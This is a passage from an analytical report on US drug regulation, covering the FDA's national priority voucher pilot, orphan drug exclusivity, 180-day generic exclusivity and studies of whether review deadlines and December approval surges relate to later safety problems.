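The FDA announced the national priority voucher in June 2025, under its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary. Despite the similar name, it differs from the older voucher in almost every respect:

| | Priority review voucher | National priority voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Review target | Six months instead of ten | One to two months |
| How a company gets one | Wins approval of an eligible drug, or buys a voucher | FDA officials select the company's drug |
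| Can the company sell it? | Yes | No |
| Time limit | None | Two years to file |
| Legal basis | Acts of Congress | An FDA pilot with no law or regulation of its own |

Hayes (2025), in *FDA announces new voucher program for drugs tied to national priorities*, reported at the launch that the FDA hadn't said how many vouchers it would award. *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* (Perrone, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, says the agency first presented the pilot as covering no more than five drugs. The FDA had awarded 18 vouchers by January 2026 and eventually awarded 22.

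To qualify, a drug had to serve at least one of five national priorities, which included filling a large unmet medical need, moving production to the United States and lowering prices. Companies could apply with a 350-word statement. Makary said that career staff would nominate the drugs, and Perrone's sources confirmed that reviewers had suggested some of the early ones, choosing drugs they could check quickly. Later, Vinay Prasad, the FDA's top medical officer, and other senior officials chose more of the drugs, and sometimes approached companies that hadn't asked. The White House also paired several vouchers with price cuts. Staff had to rush to prepare awards for Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk in time for a presidential news conference about their obesity drugs.

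This selection process gave companies little reason to shorten their trials, because they could write the 350-word statement without finished evidence, and offering a lower price might help more than filing early. In one case, though, the FDA gave out a voucher on its own initiative because of strong results from a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval. It did so in December 2025, according to FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*.

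The two-year limit could create a different kind of pressure, because a company with a drug in early development would have to finish its trials within that time or lose the fast review. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Kesselheim had criticised the agency for giving vouchers to such drugs, but his concern was that nobody yet knew whether the drugs worked.

### Approvals and delays

The first approval, in December 2025, was for a generic antibiotic. By November 2026 the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs, among them Lilly's weight-loss pill, a cholesterol pill and the first gene therapy for an inherited form of deafness. McGovern (2026) says in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that several arrived at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have. Nine other drugs were still in the programme, which leaves one that had dropped out some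 other way, such as by rejection or withdrawal.

Many reviews took longer than the target. Reuters obtained internal documents on at least seven drugs whose reviews had begun by January 2026, and the FDA had postponed its decision on four of them. Two of the postponements were for reasons related to safety or effectiveness.

One was Sanofi's Tzield, a diabetes drug already on the market, which the company wanted to sell to a new group of patients. The FDA had planned to decide by 21 November 2025. It delayed the decision for more than a month over a patient's death that it considered treatment-related, and it asked Sanofi about other serious events, including a seizure and a blood clot.

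The other was bitopertin, Disc Medicine's drug for a rare blood disorder that makes sunlight painful. A secondary measure in the trials was how long patients could spend in the sun without pain, and reviewers questioned whether it was a statistically sound sign that the drug worked. They were also checking whether people might abuse the drug. The FDA extended its review by two weeks. The company's chief executive defended the data and said they showed a solid safety record.

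### Complaints from inside the FDA

Seven current or recently departed FDA employees spoke to Perrone anonymously. Their most specific complaint concerned Lilly's weight-loss pill. For more than 30 years, FDA staff had taken 60 days to check that a new application was complete before starting the review. Lilly's executives expected approval within two months, which left no time for a 60-day check. They asked the agency to do the check in one week, and the company and the agency settled on two weeks.

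One person involved said important data on the pill's chemistry appeared to be missing, but managers still pushed staff to carry on. When reviewers objected, a senior official reportedly told them they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. The health department, which oversees the FDA, declined to discuss the case but said reviewers could adjust their timelines. In January the agency planned to decide by 10 April, well beyond two months, which gave reviewers more time than Lilly had wanted.

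The 60-day check is a form of completeness gate, and in this case the pressure to weaken it came from the developer. Lilly may have hurried its paperwork, but nothing in these accounts suggests that it shortened a trial. Any such gate is only as strict as the officials who apply it, and a very short review target gives both them and the developer a reason to let an application through without a proper check.

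Staff also complained about who made the decisions. Perrone's sources said a committee of senior officials voted on approvals, while the scientists who had studied the data had no vote. The drug centre's director and then the FDA's principal deputy commissioner declined to sign approvals because of legal doubts. The centre had also lost about a fifth of its staff in a year and was on its fifth director, according to Associated Press' *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil* (2026). Those conditions would have made any review harder, so it is difficult to say how much of the strain came from the vouchers.

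The FDA gave a different account, in which review teams made independent recommendations, the senior panel discussed them, and the centre responsible for the drug kept the final decision. Applications had to meet the same legal standards as any other. Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026) reported Makary's argument that the agency had to try new things. The pilot also gave reviewers some help by letting companies submit parts of an application early and talk to the agency more often. Such changes can save time without removing any checks.

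Several experienced outsiders weren't convinced. Kesselheim told Perrone that the FDA could not do its usual detailed review in one to two months. Peter Stein, who used to run the agency's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to *DIA*, a conference report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan* reported that Richard Pazdur, who briefly led the drug centre, thought the aim should be efficiency instead of a deadline.

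### Which harms are documented?

The concerns about Tzield and bitopertin are the best documented, because they appear in the FDA's own records. In both cases reviewers noticed the problem and took more time, which is how a regulator should prevent harm through the reviewer channel. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Reuters that the delays were a very good sign. Neither case is clear evidence of harm through the developer channel, because Tzield was on sale before the pilot existed and the bitopertin dispute was about how to interpret a measure in trials that were already finished.

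The account of Lilly's pill is weaker evidence because it comes from anonymous staff and the department declined to respond to it. It concerns the reviewer channel, since officials allegedly accepted an incomplete file. If the account is right, the FDA loosened a safeguard, but that doesn't show that the pill harmed anyone.

The most serious fear is that a one-month review would miss a danger that a ten-month review would have caught. None of the reporting on the pilot identifies an approved drug for which this happened, but that is only mildly reassuring because the first approval was in December 2025 and rare side effects can take years to emerge. Decades of older data on review deadlines are a better guide to this risk than 12 recent approvals. Neither the staff nor the outside critics reported a company cutting its own trials short to use a national priority voucher.

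### The hearing and the reported shelving

Makary resigned in May 2026 after reports that President Trump planned to fire him, partly over flavoured vaping products. Soon afterwards, Fierce Biotech's *Makary's FDA reforms 'continue to move forward' despite leadership turmoil* reported that the CNPV pilot would survive. The FDA held a public hearing about the pilot on 4 June. Companies suggested improvements, and several observers criticised the whole idea (RAPS, *Stakeholders offer suggestions for improving FDA's CNPV program*). Industry groups also wanted to know how the agency chose drugs and whether it would make the pilot permanent (RAPS, *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program*).

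On 12 November 2026, Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the pilot. According to McGovern's summary of that report, the agency had awarded no vouchers since Makary left, and its leaders had told companies that they could still apply but their applications would not advance. The senior panel had not vetted the two most recent approvals, and career scientists were again setting the timelines for the nine remaining drugs. The health department disputes that the pilot has ended and says the FDA is using feedback from the hearing to refine it.

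Whichever account is right, companies that filed early got a review under the original terms, and those still running trials may not get one. Dan Troy, a former FDA chief lawyer who defended the commissioner's power to create the pilot, had warned in January that a new administration could wipe it out "in a moment". A developer that believes such a warning has a reason to file before the program ends, even if the regulator never announces a closing date.

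## What happens when only the first applicant is protected from rivals?

Every company that meets the criteria gets a priority review voucher, so we can learn little from vouchers about how a race affects testing. US drug law also has two rewards that can shut out the second company. Orphan exclusivity goes to the first company to win approval of a drug for a rare disease, and for seven years the FDA may not approve the same drug from a rival. First-filer exclusivity goes to the first company to file a generic application that challenges a patent, and gives it 180 days without competition from other generics.

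### What orphan exclusivity covers

Congress created orphan exclusivity in the Orphan Drug Act of 1983 because companies had little reason to develop drugs that few people would buy. A disease generally counts as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 Americans. A company that develops a drug for a rare disease also gets a tax credit, originally 50 percent of its trial costs and now 25 percent, and doesn't pay the FDA's application fee.

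Orphan drug exclusivity blocks only rival versions of the same drug, which roughly means the same active molecule. *Biomarker-Defined Subsets of Common Diseases* (Kesselheim, Treasure and Joffe, 2017) mentions three orphan drugs for lung cancers with a particular change in the ALK gene: crizotinib, ceritinib and alectinib. They treat similar patients but are different molecules, so exclusivity for one didn't keep the others off the market.

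The FDA can also approve the same drug from a rival if the first company agrees or can't make enough of it. Under the FDA's regulations, a "clinically superior" version doesn't count as the same drug, so the agency can approve it during the seven years. The statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Protection for Drugs for Rare Diseases or Conditions*, defines a clinically superior drug as one that has a significant advantage in effectiveness or safety, or makes a major contribution to patient care. The rival must prove this superiority to get its own exclusivity period.

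The superiority rule reduces the reward for rushing out a poor product. If the first company's drug damages some patients' livers and a rival makes a version that doesn't, the rival can enter the market immediately. But the rival has to prove that its version is safer, which may require a direct comparison that is hard to run with few patients.

Most orphan drugs probably face no race for exclusivity. *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (Yin, 2006) leaves exclusivity out of its economic model of the Orphan Drug Act because most orphan drugs can be patented and patents give stronger protection. A company that holds the patent on a molecule usually has no rival developing the same one, so exclusivity gives it no reason to shorten its trials. It may still hurry to beat companies with different molecules, but it would do that without the Act. A race for exclusivity is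 more likely over old molecules that anyone can make.

### How much of a disease can the first company claim?

Courts and the FDA have disagreed about how much the first approval blocks. Catalyst Pharmaceuticals had exclusivity for Firdapse, a treatment for LEMS, a rare disease that weakens the muscles. Catalyst sued when the FDA approved another drug with the same active ingredient for LEMS patients aged 6 to 17. Cooley's *Better Late Than Never?* (2026) recounts that a district court sided with the FDA, but a federal appeals court ruled for Catalyst. The Orphan Drug Act barred approval of the same drug for the "same disease or condition", and the appeals court held that this covered the whole disease, not just the use the FDA had approved.

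The FDA applied the ruling only to the product in that case and otherwise kept its narrower reading, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Getting its Fix*. Mayer Brown (2025) reported in July that the agency had then lost a second case on the question. Congress settled the matter on 3 February 2026, in the same spending law that renewed the vouchers for rare childhood diseases. Exclusivity now covers only the "same approved use or indication" within a disease, including for drugs the FDA approved before the change. The law firm WSGR says the FDA had asked for the amendment.

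The scope of the exclusivity affects what companies have reason to test. If approval for one group of patients blocks rivals from the whole disease, a company does best to start with the group it can study fastest. It can then leave children or other groups that are harder to study for later without losing them to a competitor selling the same drug. Under the 2026 wording, a company must win approval for each use it wants to protect, which makes the first approval less valuable and gives companies more reason to run the next trial.

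### More trials, and narrower diseases

Companies did more research on rare diseases after the Act. In the decade before it, they brought only 10 drugs for rare diseases to market. Yin compared long-recognised rare diseases with uncommon diseases that were not rare enough to qualify, before and after the law changed, and estimated that the Act raised the annual number of new trials for the rare diseases by 68 percent. Frank Lichtenberg and Joel Waldfogel had reported a similar pattern in 2003, with the variety of drugs growing faster for rare diseases than for others.

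For the rarest diseases the increase was brief, probably because companies were reviving drugs they had shelved as unprofitable. In *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (2008), the published version of this work, Yin explains that a tax credit makes trials cheaper but doesn't raise the revenue from a tiny market. Yin credits the tax break, not exclusivity, for the growth in research. Both incentives came in the same Act, so this conclusion rests mainly on the argument that patents already gave most companies better protection than exclusivity did.

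Some companies also defined a small subgroup of a common disease, won approval for that subgroup and collected the orphan benefits. Yin estimates that about a quarter of the trials the Act generated were for subgroups created this way. At least a tenth were for drugs that companies would have tested anyway under a broader label. The practice was most common for diseases that affected slightly more than 200,000 people, where a small change of definition was enough to qualify. Doctors also prescribed these drugs far more often than the size of the approved subgroup would suggest.

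Medicine has since found many real subgroups. Kesselheim and colleagues found that 84 of 229 new drugs approved between 2009 and 2015 had orphan status, and that 13 of those 84 were for subsets of more common diseases defined by a genetic or other test. In *The Orphan Drug Act at 35*, Bagley, Berger and colleagues (2018) ask whether the Act still leads companies to develop drugs that would not otherwise exist or rewards them for drugs they would have sold anyway.

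### Thinner testing

Orphan drugs reach the market on less evidence than other drugs. Kesselheim, Myers and Avorn (2011) compared all the new cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2004 and 2010, 15 with orphan status and 12 without. They looked at the pivotal trials, the ones the FDA relied on most.

| | Orphan cancer drugs | Other cancer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of patients who took the drug | 96 | 290 |
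| Trials that assigned treatments at random | 30% | 80% |
| Trials in which neither patients nor doctors knew who got the drug | 4% | 33% |
| Trials that mainly measured whether the cancer responded | 68% | 27% |
| Trials that mainly measured how long patients lived | 8% | 27% |
| Treated patients with a serious adverse event | 48% | 36% |

The difference in serious adverse events is the weakest of these results. The odds of a serious adverse event were 1.72 times as high in the orphan trials, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.02 to 2.92, so the true difference could be very small. Patients in the orphan trials may also have already been sicker. Most of those trials had no randomised comparison group, which makes it hard to tell whether the drug or the cancer caused a given event. Kesselheim said in Fox News' *Drugs for rare cancers approved after low quality tests* that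 the findings didn't mean the drugs were necessarily unsafe, and that large trials might be unrealistic for very rare diseases.

Trial size matters directly for safety. If a side effect affects one patient in 100, it has a 62 percent chance of appearing at least once among 96 people given the drug. Among 290 people, the chance is 95 percent.

Later studies found the same gap in larger samples. *Clinical Trial Evidence Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval*, which covers cancer drugs from 2000 to 2016, reports a median of 152 participants in trials for orphan uses and 435 in trials for other uses. *Evidence available and used by the Food and Drug Administration* (Koong, Irvin and colleagues, 2025) covers all 368 new drugs, for any disease, approved from 2016 to 2023. About half were orphan drugs. The FDA relied on an average of 1.5 studies for each orphan drug and 2.4 for each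 of the others. It approved 128 orphan drugs and 53 other drugs on the basis of a single study each.

### Are the trials small because the diseases are rare?

The obvious explanation for small trials is a shortage of patients. The best evidence on this is *FDA approval, clinical trial evidence, efficacy, epidemiology, and price* (2023), a study of 455 approved uses of cancer drugs. It separates orphan uses by how common the disease is, and 64 of them are for diseases that affect more than 200,000 Americans. Companies can get orphan status for these uses by targeting a subgroup of patients.

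| Type of use | Americans affected | Median patients in trials | Supported by trials with no comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-rare orphan | Under 6,600 | 85 | 84% |
| Rare orphan | 6,600 to 200,000 | 199 | 44% |
| Orphan use within a common disease | Over 200,000 | 286 | 28% |
| Not orphan | No limit | 521 | 21% |

Rarity clearly explains a lot. Trials for more common diseases are larger and more often have a comparison group. For common diseases, orphan status makes only a modest difference, with 28 percent of orphan drug trials lacking a comparison group, against 21 percent of other trials.

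Trials for orphan uses within common diseases were still little more than half the size of trials for ordinary cancer drugs. Some of these uses cover small subgroups of patients, since 69 percent depended on a biological marker. Trials of stronger drugs also need fewer patients. In the orphan trials for common diseases, patients on the drug saw their cancer worsen or died at 0.49 times the rate of the comparison group. For ordinary cancer drugs, the figure was 0.64. The number of such events a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the logarithm of that ratio, so a trial of the weaker drug needs about 2.6 times as many events, which is more than enough to account for the difference in size.

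That explanation has two limits. Small trials can exaggerate how well a drug works, a caveat noted in the study, so the stronger effects may partly result from the trials' small size. Also, a drug's greater effectiveness doesn't reduce the number of patients needed to detect its side effects.

Outside cancer, the number of people with a disease seems to affect trial size mainly for the rarest diseases. Hee, Willis and colleagues (2017), in *Does the low prevalence affect the sample size of interventional clinical trials*, analysed 1,567 American and European trials that each covered one rare disease. After adjustment for other features of the trials, late-stage trials averaged 19 patients for diseases affecting fewer than one person in a million, 33 for those affecting 1 to 9 in a million, and 75 for those affecting 1 to 9 in 100,000. The average was only slightly higher, at 78, for diseases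 affecting 1 to 5 people in 10,000, even though these are several times more common.

A disease that affects one person in 10,000 has more than 30,000 patients in the United States. A trial of 78 people includes very few of them, so something other than the number of patients must limit its size, such as the cost, the expected sales or how much evidence the regulator will accept. Better trial designs are often possible too. *Systematic review of available evidence on 11 high-priced inpatient orphan drugs* found a randomised, placebo-controlled, double-blind trial for more than 60 percent of the drugs it covered.

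None of this makes a race for exclusivity a likely cause of limited testing. If companies were cutting back on trials to win approval first, orphan drugs should move through trials faster than other drugs. According to *Special FDA designations for drug development*, orphan drugs cost 29 percent less to develop but take about as long, because recruiting patients is slow. The tax credit also lowers the cost of enrolling each extra patient, which should encourage larger trials.

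The 13 drugs for subsets of common diseases took a median of 4.6 years from the first human trials to the application, compared with 6.9 years for cancer drugs without orphan status. All 13 also had at least one other FDA benefit meant to speed up development or review, so exclusivity is only one of several possible causes of the difference. A better test would compare drugs for similarly rare diseases according to whether a rival was working on the same molecule, but none of these studies did this.

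The record after approval is mildly reassuring. Koong and colleagues counted an average of 0.69 safety warnings per orphan drug and 0.75 per other drug, a difference well within chance. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* followed 214 orphan drugs for a median of 6.7 years. Safety findings led to label changes for 69 percent of them, but no company withdrew a drug for safety reasons. Such counts may understate the danger because, as *Thirty Years of Orphan Drug Legislation and the Development of Drugs* points out, doctors have fewer chances to notice a problem when fewer people take a drug.

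### Six months for the first generic

The generic drug market has a more direct race to file. Since 1984, a company has been able to sell a copy of an approved drug without repeating the original trials, mainly by showing that its version delivers the same active ingredient to the body in the same way. If patents still protect the original, the company can declare that the patents are invalid or that its copy doesn't infringe them. Lietzan and Post (2016) explain in *The Law of 180–Day Exclusivity* that Congress rewarded the first applicant to make such a challenge with 180 days during which the FDA could not approve later challengers.

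The reward is valuable because generic prices fall as more manufacturers enter. A company whose only competitor is the original brand can charge much more than one of six selling the same pill.

For years the FDA gave this reward only to a company that was the first to challenge the patent, was sued by the patent's owner and won. Just three applicants qualified between 1984 and 1998. After two court decisions in 1998, being first to file was enough, so companies had more reason to compete to file first. More than 60 applications had earned the exclusivity by July 2003, according to the FDA's *180-Day Exclusivity When Multiple ANDAs Are Submitted on the Same Day* (2003).

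### Queues outside the FDA

Companies or people they hired lined up outside an FDA building, and some camped for more than three weeks. The property's owners eventually banned the queues because they feared accidents and lawsuits.

The queues formed because the law often set the first possible filing date well in advance. For many new drugs, generic companies can file a patent challenge four years after the original drug's approval, so several would be ready to file on the same morning. A new patent could also lead companies to file at the same time. The brand company had 30 days to report the patent to the FDA, and generic companies often tried to file their challenge on the thirtieth day.

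In July 2003 the FDA announced that it would treat everyone who filed a valid challenge on the first day as joint first, so all of them could share the 180 days. The agency saw no public health reason to reward a company for filing minutes or seconds before another. It also rejected a lottery and the use of time stamps from its mail room. Congress wrote the sharing rule into law that December.

According to FDA Law Blog's *Rules?* (2024), some companies kept trying to be the only first applicant by sending the FDA one patent challenge after another, hoping that one would arrive just after a new patent did. A 2016 rule ended this by making challenges valid no earlier than the first working day after the FDA lists the patent, so everyone now has time to see the listing and prepare.

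The queues were wasteful, but they are weak evidence that companies rushed their testing. A company needed a finished application only when filing opened, so one that queued for three weeks gained nothing by finishing its studies three weeks early. When a new patent appeared, many companies only had to add a legal statement to an application the FDA already had. The pressure to cut tests would fall on a company that wasn't quite ready when filing opened.

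Sharing first place reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. Suppose, with invented figures, that six companies are ready on the first day and that a sole generic would earn $60 million in its 180 days. If only one can win, each has an expected gain of $10 million. If all six share, competition between them might cut the total to $30 million, or $5 million each. That halves the gain from being ready on the first day, and nobody benefits from filing earlier that day. But a company that needs one more week to finish its tests still loses $5 million, and taking another month wouldn't increase that loss.

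The FDA also requires the application to be "substantially complete", so a company can't hold first place by filing early and sending the studies later. *180-Day Exclusivity for Generics* (Brennan, 2017) includes this requirement in a summary of who qualifies. The check confirms only that the required information is there, and its quality is left to the full review, so an application with a poorly run study can still secure a place.

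It is unclear whether early filers ran poorer studies. The FDA's 2003 guidance describes the queues in detail but doesn't compare the quality of first-day and later applications. The most useful evidence would be the first-round rejection rates of the two groups for copies of the same drug. Even a clear difference might mean little for patients, because a reviewer who rejects a poor study prevents the harm. A company copying a familiar drug also has fewer dangerous unknowns it could fail to investigate than one developing a new product.

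### Losing first place

The law of December 2003 also introduced forfeiture, under which a first applicant can lose its exclusivity. The main grounds are that the company:

- doesn't win at least tentative approval within 30 months of filing, unless the delay comes from a change in the FDA's requirements;
- doesn't launch its product within the periods the law sets after approval or the end of the patent dispute;
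- withdraws its application or its patent challenge;
- makes a deal with another applicant or the patent's owner that a court or the Federal Trade Commission finds anticompetitive;
- still hasn't used the exclusivity when the patents it challenged expire.

Tentative approval means the product meets the FDA's standards but a patent or another company's exclusivity still blocks its sale. A company can therefore meet the 30-month limit while still fighting in court.

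The 30-month limit gives companies a reason to get their studies right before filing. Suppose each round of review takes ten months and repeating a failed study takes eight. A company that fails once can finish in 28 months and keep its place, but a company that fails twice can't. The limit would therefore do little to discourage a company from filing a weak application that it expected to repair on the second attempt. A shorter limit would be stricter, but it would also put more pressure on the reviewer, whose own delays count towards it.

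A company can also lose its place without doing poor work. Companies seeking to sell generic versions of Restasis, an eye drop, challenged the only patent then listed for the drug. The FDA didn't formally acknowledge their challenges until after the patent expired on 17 May 2014. It decided that the companies had been first applicants but had forfeited any exclusivity on the day the patent expired. The forfeiture rules have raised enough unusual questions that the FDA has sometimes asked for public comments before deciding a case.

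If every first applicant forfeits its exclusivity, the exclusivity ends and doesn't pass to the next company in line. Later applicants still benefit, because the FDA can approve them as soon as they are ready. But a company has no reason to rush to file second in the hope of inheriting the exclusivity.

Congress later created a separate reward for generic drugmakers, based on approval instead of filing. For some drugs with too little generic competition, the FDA can grant 180 days of exclusivity to the first applicant it approves. That applicant loses the exclusivity if it doesn't launch within 75 days. A company that files early with a poor study may lose to one that files later and passes review the first time. Orphan exclusivity also depends on approval, so a rejected application earns no protection. But the regulator's speed can decide who wins, which gives companies more reason to press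 reviewers for a quick decision.

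## Do faster reviews let more unsafe products through?

Even when a company tests its product thoroughly, a rushed reviewer can miss what the tests found. The best evidence on rushed reviews comes from US drug regulation, because the FDA has worked to deadlines for more than 30 years.

In the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs. In return, the agency agreed to decide on 90 percent of priority applications within six months and 90 percent of standard ones within twelve months, later ten. The FDA could have lost tens of millions of dollars in staff funding if it missed these targets, according to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). The law therefore gave reviewers a reason to hurry but also paid for more reviewers, so simply comparing drug safety before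 and after 1992 can't separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the added staff.

### Approvals just before the deadline

Carpenter and colleagues first checked whether the deadlines affected when the FDA approved drugs, using data on 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Before the law, approvals of standard drugs didn't bunch around the tenth or twelfth month of review. Approvals peaked in the twelfth month under the twelve-month deadline, and the peak moved to the tenth month when the deadline became ten months, which is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

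In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn linked this bunching of approvals before the deadline to safety problems in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Among the 313 drugs they studied, 7 percent of those approved in the last two months before the deadline were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 1.9 percent of the others. Drugs approved near the deadline were also more likely to get a new boxed warning, the most serious warning on a US drug label. But the length of the review itself was not linked to later problems.

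Three FDA officials disputed the finding in the same journal. The 2012 paper examined 337 drugs submitted between 1993 and 2006 and again found more withdrawals and boxed warnings among drugs approved near the deadline, as well as more safety alerts. FDA staff objected again. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli say in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounders (other differences between the drugs that could explain the result). After they corrected both, the relationship was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

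Two later studies had different results. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals, new boxed warnings and FDA safety communications together, and found more among drugs approved near the deadline. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors*, used the FDA's internal records on 219 drugs. Mezher (2017) reported in *FDA Officials* that Schick's team couldn't predict withdrawals or boxed warnings from how close to the deadline the FDA had approved a drug.

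| Study | Drugs | Safety problem | Approvals near the deadline compared with others (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn | 313 | Withdrawal | 5.5 times the odds (1.3 to 27.8) |
| Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn | 313 | New boxed warning | 4.4 times the odds (1.2 to 20.5) |
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337 | Withdrawal | 6.9 times the odds (about 1.5 to 32) |
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337 | New boxed warning | 3.3 times the odds (about 1.2 to 8.7) |
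| Downing and colleagues | 222 | Any of three kinds of event | 1.9 times the rate (1.2 to 3.1) |
| Schick, Miller and colleagues | 219 | Withdrawal or new boxed warning | No association |

The intervals for withdrawals are very wide because withdrawals are rare. Downing and colleagues counted only three among 222 drugs. With so few cases, a mistake about two or three drugs can change the result. The FDA staff's complaint about errors therefore matters, even though the staff had a stake in defending their agency.

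Their own negative result is also limited. It covers only drugs submitted after November 1997, which leaves out the first years of the deadlines, and it is based on 11 withdrawals and 30 drugs with new boxed warnings, compared with 123 events in Downing and colleagues' study. The bunching of approvals is well established, and drugs approved near the deadline probably do have more safety problems. The difference is probably closer to Downing and colleagues' factor of 1.9 than to the five- or sevenfold differences in withdrawals.

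In the same study, drugs reviewed in under 200 days had 0.46 times the rate of safety events of drugs with longer reviews, after adjustment for the drugs' other characteristics. A priority drug approved just before its six-month deadline has both a short review and a near-deadline approval. Multiplying the estimates for these two factors gives 0.87, so such a drug would be expected to have slightly fewer safety events than one that had a longer review and was approved well away from a deadline.

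### Haste, or harder drugs?

Reviewers may approve simple drugs early and leave the difficult ones until the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by adjusting for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. They also matched drugs approved near the deadline with similar ones approved at other times. They acknowledge that other differences could remain.

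Some of the gap between the groups may also come from the benefit of a second round of review, rather than from haste in the first. The law requires the FDA to make a decision by the deadline, but not to approve the drug, so the agency can meet the deadline by sending an application back. A drug approved long after its deadline has therefore often been through a second round, in which the company supplied more evidence.

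In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, however, FDA staff raised concerns about having too little time to review and debate applications, and about rushing to finish drug labels at the end of reviews. The label tells doctors what dose to give and which patients shouldn't take the drug, so a rushed label can cause harm even if approval was the right decision. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA consulted its outside advisory committees less often once it had deadlines. Drugs approved just before a deadline seemed to get even fewer of these consultations, but that difference was statistically significant in only one of two analyses.

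### The December surge

Reviewers also appear to rush when no rule requires it. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) examined more than three decades of drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.6 percent of approvals, more than twice the average for the other months. The share was 15 percent in the United States and 21 percent in the other places combined.

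Smaller surges in approvals came at the end of each month. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian approvals rose in the week before Lunar New Year, but neither rise appeared in places where the holiday isn't widely celebrated. Official targets can't easily explain the pattern, because they run from the date of each application and differ between countries. The FDA's reporting year also ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers were finishing pending work before a break.

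Drugs approved in December later had about 20 percent more reported adverse effects than drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The difference is statistically significant in the European data and just short of significant in the American data. The American difference remained after Cohen and colleagues controlled for market size, since drugs taken by more people attract more reports. When December's share of the year's approvals was 9 percentage points higher, drugs approved that month had about 10 percent more reports each. This is consistent with reviewers taking less care when they had more left to do.

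Cohen and colleagues also tested other explanations. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others in their chemistry or biological target. The researchers also considered whether companies sought distracted reviewers by filing standard applications in February and priority ones in June, which would make both due for a decision in December. American drugs due in December, judging by their filing dates, had no more adverse effects than others.

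A rushed reviewer could also reject too many drugs, but the pressures mostly favour approval. The public can see approvals immediately, while adverse effects may take years to appear. Companies and patient groups protest against rejections, but few people can protest against an unsafe approval before anyone has taken the drug.

The paper estimates that rushed reviews cause at least 1,400 deaths a year. The United States and Europe approve 77 drugs each December, and an ordinary drug draws about 1,200 adverse-effect reports. If the December drugs draw 20 percent more, that adds roughly 18,500 reports. About 1,400 of those would involve a death, at the American rate of 7.6 percent. Other assumptions raise the estimate to 9,000 deaths. Both estimates are very uncertain because a report records only a suspicion that a drug caused harm. They also leave out patients who benefited from getting a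 drug sooner.

### When faster reviews did no measurable harm

After the 1992 law, review times fell from 24.2 months in 1992 to 14.2 in 2002. By one estimate, the law accounts for about two thirds of that fall. *Do faster food and drug administration drug reviews adversely affect patient safety?* (Grabowski and Wang, 2008) found no resulting increase in harm.

Grabowski and Wang studied new drugs launched between 1992 and 2002, counting reports of serious adverse effects for each drug in its launch year and the next two years. They found no association between review time and the number of serious reports after adjusting for how widely doctors used each drug, the kind of patients who took it, how novel it was and whether it already carried a boxed warning.

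Drugs that were more novel did have more reports, and so did drugs that reached the United States soon after their launch abroad. Before the mid-1990s, most new drugs went on sale in Europe or elsewhere first, so American reviewers could learn from foreign patients' experience. A faster review can leave reviewers without that information even if they do all their usual work.

Mary Olson of Tulane University reached the opposite conclusion about speed. *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary from the US health agency AHRQ, says that she found more serious reactions after faster reviews but argued that regulators must weigh this risk against the drugs' benefits. The evidence on review length is mixed. Even if Grabowski and Wang are right, there could still be a deadline effect, because they measured how long each review took, not whether it ended just before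 the deadline.

Early advice can also save time, as in the FDA's breakthrough programme for drugs, which began in 2012. A company usually applies during or soon after its early human trials, and senior FDA staff can then advise it on which patients to study, what to measure and what to compare the drug with. The drug must still meet the same standard for approval.

Breakthrough drugs differ from ordinary ones, so comparing them directly would be misleading. *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2026) instead compares how much development times changed for breakthrough drugs and for drugs without that status, measuring each change against similar drugs from before 2012. Its co-authors include Ariel Dora Stern, whose study of medical devices found long delays for pioneers, and someone who worked at the FDA.

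The programme shortened clinical development by 23 percent. Chandra and colleagues estimate that this saved more than $5 million in the last phase of trials alone, since that phase lasts nearly 33 months on average and costs $671,000 a month. The programme helped less experienced companies most, which would fit with regulators telling them things that larger companies already knew.

Breakthrough drugs had no more adverse effects per patient than matched drugs. In an earlier version of the study, which covered 396 drugs approved between 2006 and 2018, breakthrough drugs had a higher rate of adverse effects before matching, partly because more of them treated cancer.

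That version measured adverse effects only for the first three and five months after approval. In Downing and colleagues' data, drugs that had a safety event had their first after a median of 4.2 years. The breakthrough study is therefore good evidence against an immediate rise in harm, but weak evidence about problems that take longer to appear. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* describes a study of 560 drugs in which safety actions came earlier for breakthrough drugs, which is a reason for some caution. But they also came earlier for drugs whose reviews took more than 400 days, so a long review did not guarantee safety either.

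### A deadline is different from more capacity

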